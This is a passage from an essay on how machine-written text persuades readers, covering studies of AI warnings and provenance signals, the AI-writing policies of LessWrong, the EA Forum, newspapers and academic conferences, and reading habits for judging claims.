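That loss could be serious. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with a model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 10 points. The model lowered belief far less when the researchers told it to avoid evidence and reasoned counterarguments, which suggests that people were responding to the evidence. If a warning halved this effect too, good evidence would lower belief by only about 5 points.

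The same experiment casts doubt on another possible remedy, limiting how much a model can write. Telling the model to be brief cut its output by about half, to 588 words per conversation, and the number of claims by about a third, but made no credible difference to how much people's beliefs changed. However, expert debaters tied with models that had to match their length and pace, so limits may matter only when they are severe.

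Warnings have also worked better on readers than on writers. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers chose the machine's version of their opinion about as often with a warning as without one. But people in these experiments read the warning just before they talked to the model, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that it may become less effective once people have seen it many times. A notice of intent also depends on the honesty of whoever supplies it.

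Nobody has yet tried a similar notice on an article about AI. "The author asked Claude for the strongest case that AGI is near" would be more useful than "written with AI assistance", because readers would know how the author chose the evidence.

### Showing readers the evidence

Zhang and colleagues designed a sidebar that shows how many of a text's claims have support and where the support comes from, a measure they call "provenance density". Each of their 81 participants read three summaries, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had nothing added, one had a banner saying that AI had made it, and one had the sidebar.

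| What readers saw | Average rating of false summaries | Average rating of true summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Sidebar | 3.93 | 8.08 |

The sidebar seems to have helped a great deal, but the researchers set its scores by hand, giving every true summary a high score and every false one a zero. The result therefore mostly shows that people will use a reliable answer when they have one.

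The sample was also small, and the researchers did not test every combination of topic and signal. Only about 27 people rated a false summary with the sidebar, and all of them saw the one on matcha. The true summary without a signal was always the one on quantum computing, which may have been harder to believe. That weakens the earlier finding that readers without a signal couldn't tell true summaries from false ones. True summaries also got higher ratings with the banner than without it, the opposite of a Transparency Penalty, though the topics differed too.

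A real sidebar would have to work out its own scores. The software that Zhang and colleagues built for this splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one and calculates

score = (1 − P) × tanh(S / 5).

S is the total support for all the claims, with more weight given to sources that match a claim closely or have a good reputation. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each extra source adds less. P is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers that the model gives to the same question. The researchers tested the score on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of them false. Given one true and one false answer, the score would rank the true one higher only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Support from sources alone did no better than chance, because popular misconceptions have plenty of sources.

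Another problem with the formula is that S is a total, not a share, so an article with five well-supported claims gets the same score if the author adds 15 unsupported ones. The software also treats different websites as independent sources, so five rewrites of one blog post could count as five sources. On AI timelines, it might score a much-repeated guess higher than a careful new forecast. The sidebar in the experiment avoided the problem with totals by showing both how many claims there were and how many had support.

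In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people saw headlines with ChatGPT's verdict on whether each headline was accurate, and their ratings closely followed the verdicts. A remedy that targets evidence can therefore change beliefs where an authorship label often can't, but it will do harm whenever the verdict is wrong.

Hardly any remedies target the wording itself. Röttger and colleagues tried one that picks the least extreme of several drafts, but writers liked the results less. Another remedy, making models stick to the truth, targets the evidence before it reaches readers. In earlier experiments, it weakened a model's arguments for false conspiracy theories.

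### Rules on two forums

The forum LessWrong rewrote its rules on machine-written text in March 2026 and said it would enforce them more strictly. Authors must put machine-written text in marked blocks that name the model. This rule covers text that a model substantially edited and text that a model drafted and a person revised, but not light edits, or facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help. The site also scans the rest of each post with detection software and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. An earlier guideline had asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The moderators say that the style rule amounted in practice to a ban, which they enforced very inconsistently on existing users.

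LessWrong's moderators rely on the argument that machine-written text is not testimony, and worry that an author asked about a confident claim may turn out not to believe it. They also think that models often change a text's meaning when they edit it, and that authors miss the changes. The studies of paraphrasing support the claim that meaning changes, since models often changed how certain a sentence sounded.

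Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, objected that the rule treats very different amounts of human effort alike. He often dictates a full draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He thought the rule would force him to label several popular posts in a way readers would take as a sign of "slop". He proposed letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it. A moderator answered, "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", and added that even established users often get it wrong. But the moderators told Nanda that his posts were fine, and they had scored zero on the detector.

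The exchange shows how much depends on judgement, since the moderators say in a footnote that they will know "substantially" edited text when they see it. If they can't trust authors to judge whether a text is still their own, a detector is a crude substitute, because it measures how the text sounds and not whether the author believes it. Its mistakes also matter more when judging a single post than when counting machine-written posts among thousands.

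Another commenter thought it more important to know whether a model supplied the facts and arguments than whether it supplied the words. The rule lets an author reword a chatbot's bad argument without labelling it, but requires someone who has checked every sentence of a machine's draft to label the whole draft. Because the rule uses wording to police authorship and does not address the evidence, it makes most sense for personal forecasts.

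Several readers also failed to notice where the marked blocks began and ended. The moderators had deliberately made the markings subtle, so that readers who wondered who wrote a passage could check, but this gives little protection to readers who don't think to ask.

In May 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can), began requiring authors to disclose machine-written text at the top of a post. In July it began scanning posts with the detector Pangram and automatically labelling them as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Posts with low scores get no label. Tremlett and Francis (2026) explain in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that self-disclosure had failed because some authors disclosed minor uses unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort machine text and claimed to have edited it heavily. Authors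 can see the label before they publish and ask the moderators to change it.

Tremlett and Francis rejected a ban because models help some people express their ideas and some readers don't mind. They also didn't want to leave everything to readers' votes, because they had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, or none. These posts illustrate the worry about fluent prose, although they wasted readers' time without necessarily leading them to believe anything false.

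Owen Cotton-Barratt objected to the original requirement because a disclosure at the top makes AI use look bad, so people might avoid using AI even when it would improve their posts. Tremlett replied that the policy was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for final drafts. Brad West objected that someone could repeat a model's mistakes in their own words without a label, while careful collaboration with a model would need one. Nick Laing answered that he wants to know whether he is talking to a person, however good the ideas are. He added that readers can judge an argument but can't see whose words they are reading.

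West and Laing want different things from the label. The label serves Laing's purpose fairly well. As a guide to what to believe, it has the problem West raises and may also lead readers to trust unlabelled posts too much. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little machine text get no label, which is fair to authors but makes a missing label less informative.

### Newspapers and conferences

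Opinion editors disagree about whether to tell readers that AI helped write a piece. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed in August 2026 that AI had helped draft his *Wall Street Journal* column on the bond market, and compared it to using a calculator. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026) quotes the paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, who said that what matters is whether a piece is the author's original argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". The paper added no note for readers, even after Druckenmiller's admission (Nover, 2026, *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*). Its newsroom has separate standards, and some of its reporters and their union raised concerns about the precedent (LoGiurato, 2026, *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*).

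The *Financial Times* was stricter the same month. After learning that AI had condensed a longer draft of a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, the newspaper added a note to the column and pointed out that its code bans the use of AI in the writing process.

Gigot's test has some merit because it requires a real person to hold the opinion and answer for it. But it favours people who are already well known, and it can't show whether the column sounds more certain than its author is. An editor could check that by asking the author how likely the main prediction is to come true and comparing the answer with the draft.

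Some academic conferences accept machine-written text but want proof that the authors understand it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the results. STOC requires this because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers also publish all submissions with the authors' names and limit each author to five papers. They describe these rules as experiments.

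The video is meant to replace a signal of understanding that once took effort to produce and that AI has made easy. Explaining a subject for half an hour is still much easier for someone who understands it. The video is an imperfect signal because an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote, and a recording can't answer questions. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. That could hurt good researchers who speak badly or are not fluent in English.

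Watching all the videos would take a lot of time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would total about 694 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if only one person watched each video.

STOC's video rule is a more useful check on authorship than a label because it tests what the authors know rather than how they produced their sentences. Reviewers can check the proofs separately. Nobody can check a forecast about AGI in the same way, but a similar video could at least show whether the forecaster had reasons for choosing 2032 over 2045.

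FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, has also relaxed its rules. It banned machine-generated text for its 2026 meeting but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility for the work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026).

### What a reader can do

A reader can list an article's claims, with the source or reason for each, before deciding whether to believe it. Suppose an article argues that AGI will arrive by 2032 and makes 12 claims. Five have no source, four come from the same survey, two are measurements of current models, and one is the author's own expectation. The reader then has four things to weigh instead of 12: the survey, the two measurements and the author's judgement. The list also removes most of the style, so the claims look much the same whether the article was elegant or clumsy.

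Nobody seems to have tested this habit directly. The sidebar experiment comes closest, but there the researchers had done the checking. Laboratory work offers some support, since repetition did not make statements seem truer to people who had considered their accuracy on first reading.

Reminding people to think about accuracy may not be enough. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 749 Americans to five groups. The group that got such a reminder did no detectably better than people with no briefing at telling true claims from false ones that GPT-4o had written. Another group learned about common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and practised spotting them. They also read that a claim isn't false just because someone promotes it with a persuasive technique.

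This training did not significantly improve people's judgement overall, but it helped with unfamiliar topics, where the gap between their ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the training did not make people suspicious of everything. It may help less with a calm, well-organised article on AI timelines, which might not use any of the strategies people learned.

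Knowing the subject may not be enough either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people with more experience in a field were no better at resisting a model that argued for wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were better at resisting it, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that enjoyment. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making more effort would make someone harder to mislead.

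A reader can also ask what instructions the model had. Learning the instructions halved a chatbot's persuasive effect, so this habit has the best evidence. That evidence doesn't extend to articles or to cases where the model is right. The reader of an article would usually have to ask its author for the instructions.

Other habits are untested but follow from how machine text can mislead. A reader can trace a forecast back to the person who made it and look for the probability and hedges that a summary may have dropped. She can write down her own estimate and range before reading, so that she can see any change afterward and check whether something on her list of claims justifies it. She can also ask a model for the best case against the article. A list of claims with sources would be safer than an essay, which would give her a second set of fluent, one-sided arguments.
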